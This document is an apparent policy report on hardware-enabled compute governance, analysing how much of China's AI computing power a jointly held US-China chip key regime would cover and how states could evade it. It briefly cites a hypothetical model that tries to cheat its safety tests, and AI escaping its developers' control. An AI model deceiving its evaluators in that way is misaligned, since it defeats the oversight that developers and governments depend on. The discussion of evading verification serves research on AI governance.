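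Counting cards gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. For example, NVIDIA's H20, designed to comply with earlier US export limits, has only about 0.15 H100e of computing power, while Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.79. If a buyer installed one of each, the H20 would be half the cards but provide only 16% of the computing power.

Measuring share by spending has a different problem, because the result changes with prices. Huawei has raised its prices steeply since the summer, so its share of spending can grow even if it sells no more chips. TMTPost doesn't say which measure Bernstein used, but a brokerage would normally track spending. If so, some of the gap between Bernstein's 8% for NVIDIA and IDC's 34% could arise because many of the NVIDIA cards are cheap.

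Coverage is best measured in H100e, since a joint key regime is meant to govern computing power, but H100e figures are also the hardest to obtain. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC has not said which products make up NVIDIA's 34% share, or whether they include the powerful B200 and B300. NVIDIA's 678,000 cards would add up to about 100,000 H100e if they all had the power of an H20, and 678,000 H100e if they were all H200s. Chinese makers should produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or 550,000 in an average half-year. The card count is therefore compatible with an NVIDIA share of anywhere from 16% to 55% of new computing power.

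### What Washington and Beijing let in

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are well over the limit. A company's sales to China also can't exceed half of its US sales of the same product, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

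Few H200s have reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wants the rest kept outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting. Regulators have told companies they can send H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

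Beijing therefore now limits these sales at least as much as Washington does. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes a Chinese licensing system alongside the American one, so each shipment to the mainland needs two approvals.

NVIDIA's accounts also suggest that few H200 chips have been sold to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that these sales made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 30,000 chips. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue has since grown to $107.6 billion a quarter, by its own figures, and its forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

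If NVIDIA sold almost no data-centre chips to China in the first half of 2026, the 678,000 cards in IDC's count are hard to explain. Some may have been weaker cards that need no export licence, and others may have come from stock that distributors already held. Server makers may also have bought chips elsewhere and brought them into China, with or without permission. The published figures don't show how many cards fall into each group, and this is the largest uncertainty in any estimate of coverage.

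### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The scale may well have changed since then. Investigators are now looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Its deals with NVIDIA reportedly came to $12 billion, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

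Smuggling could raise coverage if the requirement applied to all American chips rather than only to exports. If NVIDIA built the keys into every chip it makes, a smuggled chip would have them too and would need an operating licence, just as a legal one would. But if NVIDIA built them only into chips meant for China, smugglers would buy the unkeyed version sold elsewhere. Smugglers would also have a strong reason to attack the mechanism, and a chip whose mechanism they had disabled would no longer count as keyed.

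### A worked example for 2026

If every American chip sold in China in 2026 had been keyed and no Chinese chip had been, keyed chips would have accounted for 8% + 12% = 20% of chip spending. This assumes that Bernstein's shares measure spending.

Coverage by computing power takes a few more steps:

1. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. If that is half of the market, the whole market is worth $24 billion and the American share is worth $4.8 billion.
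2. If American companies sell only H200-class chips at $30,000 each, $4.8 billion buys 160,000 chips, or 160,000 H100e.
3. Chinese makers produce about 1.1 million H100e. Coverage is therefore 160,000 / 1,260,000, or about 13%.

So coverage by computing power would be lower than coverage by spending. Although NVIDIA's chips are much better than Huawei's, the ones it can legally sell to China are old and expensive for the computing power they provide. If China could buy the B300, which costs about $11,500 per H100e on Epoch AI's figures, the same $4.8 billion would buy about 420,000 H100e, and coverage by computing power would rise to 28%.

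| Measure | Share of 2026 sales in China that would be keyed |
|---|---|
| Cards, first half of the year (IDC, NVIDIA only) | 34% |
| AI server market (TrendForce, all foreign suppliers) | 21% |
| Spending (Bernstein, NVIDIA and AMD) | 20% |
| H100e, if all American chips were B300s | 28% |
| H100e, if all American chips were H200s | 13% |
| H100e, counting only the 20,000 H200s reported by August | 2% |

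The H200 case is probably the best guide to what coverage would be if American companies sold as much as Bernstein expects. The last row is closer to the licensed trade that reporters have been able to confirm, though it leaves out AMD, smuggled chips and everything sold since August. The calculation also treats Huawei's revenue forecast as actual revenue. Huawei made that forecast before its latest price increases, so the market may be worth more than $24 billion. In that case a 20% American share would mean more chips, and coverage would be somewhat higher than 13%.

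### Chips already installed

The share of installed chips that carry the keys would rise slowly, because every chip now in China lacks them, including the 2.2 million NVIDIA cards that IDC counted in 2025 alone. NVIDIA could write new firmware for some of its older chips, but their owners could decline to install it.

If owners keep all their old chips, the keyed share of the total stock of computing power is s × (1 − 1/G), where s is the keyed share of new computing power and G is the factor by which the stock has grown since the first keyed sale. If s is 20%, the upper end of a realistic range for now, and the stock grows by 50% a year, the keyed share of the stock is 7% after one year (when G is 1.5), 11% after two, 14% after three and 17% after five. If s is 13%, it is 9% after three years.

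Faster growth or earlier retirement of old chips would speed this up, but coverage could never exceed s. Even if Chinese firms scrapped every chip they own today, the stock would then consist entirely of new purchases, 80% of which would still be unkeyed.

These estimates assume that the American share of sales stays constant, but it has been falling. If it instead starts at 20% and halves every year, while the stock still grows at 50% a year, coverage is 7% after one year and peaks at about 8% after two. It then declines because the stock of unkeyed chips grows faster than the stock of keyed ones. A delay of a few years would therefore not only postpone coverage but also reduce it, since China might be buying very few American chips by the time keyed ones went on sale.

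### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies also use American chips without importing them. Data centre operators in Malaysia or Singapore buy the chips and rent them out, and engineers in China use them over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed as serving Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

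Rental on this scale could rival China's own chip production. Megaspeed's deals reportedly total $12 billion, which would buy 400,000 H100e at $30,000 each, or about a million at the B300's lower price per H100e. A million is nearly as much as all Chinese makers will produce in 2026. The true figure is lower if the deals include servers and networking equipment, and the purchases may have been spread over several years.

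Coverage is higher if keyed chips that Chinese firms rent abroad count as part of China's computing power. In the worked example, 160,000 of 1.26 million new H100e, or 13%, were keyed. Adding 500,000 H100e of new keyed chips rented abroad raises coverage to 38%. The 500,000 is only illustrative, because there is no reliable public total for how much Chinese firms rent.

The United States is now trying to restrict this trade. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November a company has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters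 in China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based there, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Operators can't stay under it by splitting a cluster across several buildings, because the rule adds up data centres that are linked to work as one. The rule also applies when a data centre buys chips for other customers and later switches them to Chinese customers. Operators that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

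The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diversion. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over parts of the rule, including how to count linked data centres and what the department says about the legality of past rentals. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

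If the department refuses most licences, Chinese firms will have less computing power, but a larger share of it will be unkeyed. If it grants them, it could require keyed chips as a condition, which would extend the keys to computing power that Beijing's import rules don't cover. Export controls therefore work against joint keys here, because the keys cannot govern an American chip that Washington keeps from a Chinese customer. Beijing's H200 policy has a more mixed effect, because it keeps American chips out of mainland data centres but lets Chinese companies own them elsewhere, where they would still count towards coverage of the computing power China uses.

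### Ascend chips sold outside China

Huawei's exports would spread unkeyed chips to countries where nearly all AI computing power is now American. So far the known plans are small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement within days. Even if all 3,000 had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 2,400 H100e. That month the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910 series without permission could violate US export rules, even outside the United States.

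Shortages at home are probably a bigger obstacle. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, as Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China says in the Associated Press story, so each Ascend that Huawei exports is one fewer for customers in China. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, that would be about 88,000 H100e. NVIDIA will make about 23 million H100e this year, so coverage outside China would fall by less than half a percentage point.

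The effect on a single country could be much larger. A government that wanted a large cluster outside the joint key regime could buy one from Huawei. The November rule may also make Huawei more attractive in the five countries that now need American licences, especially to local data-centre companies, which don't get the exemption for US-headquartered buyers.

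## Is a key regime worth anything if Chinese chips stay outside it?

The value of a key regime that leaves out Chinese chips depends on what the two governments want the keys to do. If Washington mainly wants to attach conditions to the chips it exports, Huawei's output hardly matters. A rough balance of computing power could also survive, because Huawei's output this year is under 4% of NVIDIA's. But an absolute limit on the size of training runs could not survive, because a run on about 400 of Huawei's 910C chips could exceed the strictest proposed limit in three months.

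If only American-designed chips were keyed, the regime would also benefit China more, because China could check most of what American developers do, while the United States could check very little of what Chinese developers do.

### Conditions on exported chips

Export conditions apply to particular chips rather than to all the computing power in a country. The US Commerce Department could, for example, approve a shipment of H200s to one data centre in Shanghai on condition that the chips stay there and take no part in training runs above a certain size. Each chip would need an operating licence and would stop working if it could not show it was near an approved server. This would work equally well however many chips Huawei made. Aarne and Petrie likewise count unkeyed chips as a threat to a system that upholds global norms, but not to one that only controls what certain actors do with certain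 chips.

However, a condition on a chip does not bind the chip's owner. If the condition stops a company from using its H200s for a large training run, the company can try the same run on Ascends. Washington would have kept American hardware out of the run, probably making it slower and more expensive, but would not have prevented it.

Washington also doesn't need a joint key for this, because it could issue and withdraw licences with an American key alone. If withdrawing a licence took both signatures, Beijing could protect a buyer that broke the conditions by refusing to sign. But joint custody would give Chinese buyers some protection against an arbitrary American shutdown, so more of them might accept keyed chips.

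How much the conditions achieve depends on how many chips the United States exports. McGuire calculates that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and gives this as a reason not to sell them. Those chips equal 3 million H100e, and Chinese makers will produce about 1.1 million H100e this year, so the conditions would have covered 73% of the combined supply. At the present level of exports, they would cover very little of it.

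### Assurance about American conduct

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could use keyed chips to prove that nobody has trained a model above a given size on them. Almost all the AI chips in American data centres are American designs. If the keys went into every new American-designed chip, China could eventually check most American AI development.

The regime would have to include more than NVIDIA, though. Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Older chips without keys would also remain in use for a while. According to the same list, AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the past year. If the American stock kept growing at that rate and owners kept their old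 chips, keyed chips would make up 62% of it after one year and 85% after two.

Washington would get much less in return. In the worked example for 2026, only about 13% of the new computing power sold in China would have been keyed, and even that figure overstates the regime's value. Chinese developers decide which job runs on which chips, so anyone planning a forbidden training run would use the unkeyed ones. Compliance on the keyed 13% is therefore weak evidence about the other 87%. An American developer with the same plan would first have to find unkeyed chips.

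*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that there is no undeclared computing. Keys in American chips would help with both tasks in the United States. In China they would help with the first task for a small part of the computing power, and they would hardly help with the second. The paper also points out that one-sided compliance can put the compliant state at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. For instance, if a certain kind of AI system could escape its developers' control, it would threaten everyone even if only one country built it.

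The imbalance is worse if the keys control chips as well as verify them. China could then stop most American AI computing by refusing to renew licences, while its own Ascend chips kept running. Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar case, in which a state finds a way around the mechanism on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. A state with a large supply of unkeyed chips could refuse in the same way without first having to get around the mechanism.

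Keys on American chips alone would still have some use for Washington. Aarne and Petrie imagine a developer whose model makes a sophisticated attempt to cheat its safety tests. The developer's government might want to warn its rivals, but they could dismiss the warning as a trick to make them slow down. Signed records from keyed chips would make the warning more credible, and the United States could supply them even if no Chinese chip was ever keyed.

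### A balance of computing power

A lead in AI may keep growing, because AI systems can speed up AI research. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state falling behind might therefore take drastic action while it still can. They suggest reassuring it with measures such as limits on each side's training runs, a cap on total data-centre computing, shared access to leading models, and a mutual veto over new development.

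Small errors are tolerable for this purpose. Suppose the two sides agree that China may add a quarter as much computing power each year as the United States does. If American additions equal NVIDIA's 2026 output of 23 million H100e, China's allowance would be 5.75 million H100e. If China also secretly kept all of Huawei's 880,000 H100e, it would have 6.63 million, or 29% of the American figure instead of 25%. That would be a serious breach of trust, but the United States would still be ahead.

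Huawei's share looks larger when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic for running models. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, it will ship 1.4% as much memory bandwidth as NVIDIA in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 2028 figure is about three times Huawei's share of arithmetic that year, but still small enough not to upset a balance.

However, a balance may not need keys. A cap on total computing power depends on counting chips, and Aarne and Petrie say tracking them through the supply chain would be enough. Keys would matter more for the veto, which is meant to give the lagging state some leverage over the leader. China has far less computing power, so it would benefit most from a veto, and putting keys only in American chips would be enough to give it one. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to resist such an arrangement and prefer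 a narrower promise that their AI will not threaten other states' security.

### An absolute cap on training runs

Unlike a balance, which compares two totals, a cap applies to every cluster of chips large enough to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its analysis of AI agreements on the principle that any place with enough computing power to violate the agreement has to be under control.

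An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% of that speed, one H100e performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Huawei's entire 2026 output of 880,000 H100e would complete about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations over the same period.

The largest publicly known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The chips Huawei makes in a year could therefore do more than five such runs in 90 days. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers seldom publish these figures, so the largest runs are probably bigger now. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If that has continued, the largest runs now take around 5 × 10²⁷ operations,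 and a full year of Huawei's chips could do only about half of one in 90 days.

Proposed caps are mostly far below this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

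| Operations | What it corresponds to | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Cap proposed by Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.04% |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,300 | 0.15% |
| 10²⁵ | A looser proposed cap | 3,200 | 0.4% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 160,000 | 18% |
| 10²⁷ | The loosest proposed caps | 320,000 | 37% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | Largest runs in late 2026, if the trend held | 1,600,000 | 180% |

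A single CloudMatrix system has about as much computing power as 300 H100s and could reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three months. Huawei says customers have more than 1,000 of these systems. A joint key regime that left out Chinese chips therefore could not enforce the cap in China, however well it controlled NVIDIA's chips.

It is less clear whether a cap of 10²⁷ would hold. Exceeding it within 90 days would take more than a third of the chips Huawei makes in a year, all working on one job. But a developer willing to take longer would need fewer chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could do it in two years, generously assuming that they never stop. At 40% of full speed, it would take about 40,000.

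The same logic applies to third countries. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to include everyone, because otherwise the nearest competitor would carry on. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Could Huawei's chips really do this?

All these figures assume that Chinese chips can train large models about as efficiently as their specifications suggest, and there are reasons to doubt this. Nobody could use all 880,000 H100e for one run, because the chips belong to many owners in many places. 950PRs, which are meant for processing prompts, account for about 380,000 of the H100e. Without the 950PRs, the 90-day total falls from 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations to about 1.6 × 10²⁷.

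Leaving the 950PRs out altogether would be risky. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that developers could probably use inference chips for training without much effort. The paper cites a blog post that explains how to train on Amazon's Inferentia. Makers who wanted to prove that a chip was useless for training would have to design it to be so.

Software is a bigger problem. DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascends shows that having enough chips does not guarantee a working model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, and will otherwise manage with Chinese chips at a higher cost.

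Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e of Ascend 910B and 910C chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and should have 141,000 by early 2028. It has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If all of Horinger's chips worked on a single job at 40% of full speed, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in under nine hours and complete about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, half the number used to train Grok 4.

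If Huawei's software were so poor that the chips reached only 10% of full speed, Horinger would need a day and a half to pass 10²⁴ operations and about two years to match Grok 4's training compute. Poor software could therefore keep Chinese chips away from the frontier, but they would still exceed a low cap.

### States that can make their own chips

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing in a flexHEG system could stop a country with its own chip industry from starting to make chips without the mechanism. The parties would therefore have to keep renegotiating which chips need it, and would ideally want every state that can make AI chips to join. Aarne and Petrie also concede that if only some data centres have keyed chips, an AI race could continue in secret in the others.

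Their main reassurance is that a state that started making unkeyed chips again could leave only gradually, which would give the others a chance to react. They add that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states could divide up production to keep it that way.

This reassurance depends on everyone starting inside the agreement. China already makes unkeyed chips, so it would not have to resume production, and no sudden change would alert the United States. The point about supply chains is stronger, because Huawei still depends on foreign memory for many of its chips and an agreement could restrict that memory. But export controls already restrict it, with or without joint keys.

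### Would the agreement hold?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether states would stick to a flexHEG agreement. In the game, two rival states or blocs can each cooperate or secretly break the rules to get ahead. If one breaks them, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement too, and they race until one wins or there is a catastrophe.

The payoffs are relative to continued cooperation, which is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI, is also worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the side that broke the rules first wins with probability p. Breaking the rules is therefore worth W × (1 − d) × p on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

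Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 because they assume states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They set d at 10%, partly because of a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. W × (1 − d) is then 1.35, so the agreement is stable if p is below 1 / 1.35, or about 0.74. A state would need to be about three-quarters sure of winning before cheating made sense.

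The result is sensitive to W. If winning is worth 2, the threshold for p falls to 0.56, although raising d to a third brings it back to 0.75. If d is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that this level is 1 − 1/W, or one-third when W is 1.5, although they give it as 1/W, which would be two-thirds. They also admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than go extinct, so racing may be more tempting than it is in the model.

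The model assumes that both sides are equally bound. Suppose instead that China has unkeyed chips, and that its use of them causes the United States an expected loss L while the agreement is in force. L could include the chance of a catastrophe caused by a forbidden training run. Cooperation is then worth 1 − L to Washington, which will stay in the agreement only if 1.35 × p is less than 1 − L.

If Washington thinks a race would be even, p is 0.5 and it will accept a loss of up to about a third. But it has far more computing power and may think it would probably win. If it puts its chance of winning at 70%, it will accept a loss of only about 5%. At 80%, it won't stay in the regime even with full coverage unless it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 17%.

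For China, by contrast, openly breaking the agreement is worth only about 0.4 if it has a 30% chance of winning an open race, much less than cooperating. But China also has a third option, which the original game leaves out: it can stay in the agreement, benefit from American restraint, and secretly use its unkeyed chips. This is worth at least as much as cooperating, and it triggers no alarm because it involves no key. With partial coverage, the agreement is therefore more likely to fail because Washington leaves than because Beijing openly breaks it. The risk of Washington leaving is greater under a cap, where L could be large, than under a balance of computing power, where L is probably small.

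Partial coverage also affects how the two governments should use the keys. If the keys enforce rules and both states must sign any change, the United States could not quickly lift the restrictions on its own chips after discovering a Chinese violation, whereas it could respond at once if the keys only verify what chips have done. Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, because the side that cheats first has less time to build a lead. Their argument is stronger when only one side's chips are fully covered.

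### The case for partial coverage

The best argument for starting with American chips alone is that it would delay forbidden runs. If keyed chips blocked these runs, Chinese developers would have to use slower chips with worse software. At 40% of full speed, Horinger would need about six months for a run the size of Grok 4's, while Colossus 2 would need less than two weeks. Delay matters because a later run with better hardware and methods can overtake a slow one. Parshall estimates that, under a strict agreement, no run longer than about two years would be worth starting for this reason. But delay doesn't help when the cap is so low that Horinger could pass it within a few hours.

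Partial coverage could also set a precedent. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG technology to grow out of commercial demand for security and American export controls, and to become an international system only later. Governments are more likely to trust a mechanism that has already survived years of attacks on millions of chips. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that informal verification could grow into a formal agreement. This seems plausible, but Chinese chipmakers might never follow.

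A third argument is that keys make cheating bigger and easier to spot, because a state that can't use its keyed chips for a forbidden run has to build a separate cluster. Parshall's 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that load. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites above 10,000 H100e, though not necessarily those a state had worked hard to conceal.

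This argument works only if the agreement also restricts unkeyed chips, because otherwise China has no need to hide them. Horinger is not a secret. Epoch AI has followed its construction in satellite images, down to the fans on its cooling towers, but the images can't show what the chips inside are computing.

### Would keys drive buyers to Huawei?

The strongest objection to partial coverage is that it could shrink over time. The regime would give Chinese companies a new reason to buy Ascend chips, which only Beijing can restrict, instead of NVIDIA chips, which Washington and Beijing can both restrict. The companies most worried about the rules would probably switch first, so the regime would lose the users it most needed to cover.

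Switching would also improve Huawei's products. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's software got better partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed weak points. Export controls are now sending more of that work to Huawei, and keys could send more still. More computing power would then be outside the regime's reach, and each unkeyed chip would be more useful.

For now, this effect is probably small. Since Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, a buyer put off by keys would mostly have to outbid another Chinese buyer for an Ascend, which would raise the price without adding much to the supply of unkeyed chips. That will change as Chinese memory production grows. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, by 2028 Huawei will be able to use Chinese HBM to make chips with about eight times as much total computing power as it can this year, and buyers who dislike the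 keys will find it easier to avoid them.

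## How could joint keys be built into chips made in China?

Huawei's server processors already check signatures when they start up, and its Ascend AI chips seem to have similar security features, so building a jointly held key into new Ascend chips might take little or no new circuitry. It would be much harder to convince Washington that the chips accept only that key and that no factory is making chips without it.

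### What Huawei's chips already contain

Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators alongside Kunpeng, its line of server processors. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the company programs each Kunpeng's root keys into eFuses, switches in the silicon that can be set only once.

When a Kunpeng processor starts, code in its read-only memory checks the firmware's root public key against a hash in the eFuses. The chip then uses that key to verify a second-level certificate, and uses the certificate to verify the rest of the boot firmware, as Huawei explains in its secure boot guide.

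Outside laboratories have examined parts of this process. Huawei says the Kunpeng's boot firmware and security module have passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories test a product against its maker's security claims. Huawei has published the claims for the security module's firmware. These evaluations are a useful precedent for outside review, although the Kunpeng is not an AI chip.

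In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) says Ascend chips have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where even the machine's administrators can't read model weights or user data. The white paper also describes a platform that combines Ascend and Kunpeng chips and has "dual hardware RoTs" (roots of trust), which suggests the Ascend has its own. Huawei Cloud's *Before You Start* says customers who reinstall an Ascend server's driver or firmware can't go back to an older version.

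Huawei's product documentation suggests that some of these features are new and limited. *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* describes how to connect accelerators and other devices to a protected virtual machine on a Kunpeng server. It lists only two accelerators as verified, both NVIDIA models, and warns that the function "does not support device authentication", so the virtual machine can't confirm that the device is genuine. *Change Description* says a later release added support for one Ascend 310P. *Feature Updates* then announced protected containers for inference jobs on a single Ascend card. A joint key regime would need to cover much larger systems like CloudMatrix, which has 384 chips.

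Outsiders cannot tell from any document which keys a particular Ascend chip contains or whether a hidden command bypasses the signature check. Chip companies also rarely disclose who can sign firmware and under what safeguards. A joint key regime would have to open all of this to inspection.

### Hygon, Cambricon and Chinese security standards

Hygon's server processors, but not its AI accelerators, have a security system called CSV. OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source community, explains that CSV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, measures the software at launch and supports remote attestation. In April 2026 Hygon announced that its accelerators also support confidential and trusted computing, but GMT8 Press' report, *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026), has no technical detail.

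Cambricon, Huawei, T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX helped draft a security standard for data-centre AI chips, the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025). The Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC) issued it in November 2025, and it took effect on 28 May 2026. It is a group standard, which companies adopt voluntarily, so the companies that helped write it may not follow it. Even for companies that adopt it, several of the features that joint keys would need are optional.

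| Feature | Status in the CSAC standard | Use in a joint key regime |
|---|---|---|
| Unique chip identity | Required | Tells inspectors which chip they are dealing with |
| Check on firmware updates | Required | Rejects updates without valid signatures |
| Protection against older firmware | Required | Stops owners from going back to laxer rules |
| Secure on-chip storage for keys | Required | Protects the chip's private key |
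| Check on firmware at every startup | Recommended | Catches firmware that someone installed without an update |
| Identity certificate from a hardware root of trust | Recommended | Makes attestation possible |
| Resistance to electrical attacks at startup | Recommended | Stops owners from forcing a chip to skip its checks |

A chip could therefore meet every requirement and still be unsuitable for joint keys. For example, if it checked signatures only during updates, its owner could write altered firmware directly to the chip's firmware memory, and the chip would run it at the next startup.

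The tests for the optional features are also fairly mild by a treaty's standards. To test whether a chip resists electrical attacks, a laboratory has to try at least 10,000 times to disrupt the chip's startup by changing the voltage, frequency or temperature, but a state trying to break a treaty could try millions of times.

The CSAC standard also requires the chip's cryptography to have a certificate from a centre under China's State Cryptography Administration. China has its own public algorithms for this, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. US government systems use a different set, which the US standards agency NIST approves. A chip with two separate root keys could check an SM2 signature from Beijing and a NIST-approved one from Washington, so neither side would have to rely on the other's algorithms.

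### Replacing Huawei's key with a joint one

If Ascend chips start up the same way as Kunpeng chips, the cheapest way to build in a joint key is to change what Huawei writes into the eFuses. The two governments would generate a key pair together, with each holding a share of the private key. Huawei would then program the hash of the joint public key into each new chip instead of the hash of its own public key. A joint signature has the same form as an ordinary one, so the chip's circuits could stay the same.

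The second-level certificate would also need a joint key, because otherwise Huawei could sign new firmware without American consent. The jointly signed firmware could then require an operating licence.

This approach would require both governments to sign with the same algorithm. If each insisted on its own, the chip would need to check two signatures, and Huawei would probably have to change the code in the chip's read-only memory. That code is part of the silicon, so changing it means revising the die.

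Chips that Huawei has already sold are harder to convert, because nobody can reset their eFuses. Huawei could sign one more firmware update that makes these chips require a joint signature for later updates. Rollback protection, which blocks older firmware, would stop owners from undoing the change. But Huawei would still have its original key and could use it to sign another update that removed the requirement.

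Even in new chips, a joint key would be only as trustworthy as the hardware around it. Huawei designs that hardware and could hide a second key in it, so the United States would want a security processor that Huawei did not design alone.

### Who would design the security processor?

Aarne and Petrie consider adapting an existing security module. This would be quick, but makers often build such modules so tightly into their own products that other companies can't easily copy them. Commercial pressure to release chips quickly also leaves less time for security testing. Even an open design could contain a subtle weakness, and they point to speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

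China already has a model for a separate security processor, the trusted platform control module (TPCM). It is part of Trusted Computing 3.0, a Chinese framework that relies on "self-controlled" Chinese cryptography and control chips, according to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*. The national standard for the module, *GB/T 40650-2021*, is recommended rather than mandatory.

Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a version of the module for Kunpeng servers. The module is in the server's management controller, which controls the power and starts before the main processor. It checks the firmware before the processor can run it, then keeps monitoring the server and can disable processor cores or force a reboot if it finds unauthorised software. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD*, built a version into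 a solid-state drive, so the module doesn't have to be part of the management controller.

The TPCM, which protects a server's owner from attackers, shows that Chinese engineers are used to giving one processor authority over another. A joint key regime, however, has to protect other countries from the owner, who could get around the TPCM by moving the Ascend chips to a server without one. The security processor therefore has to be inside the Ascend's own package or a sealed enclosure.

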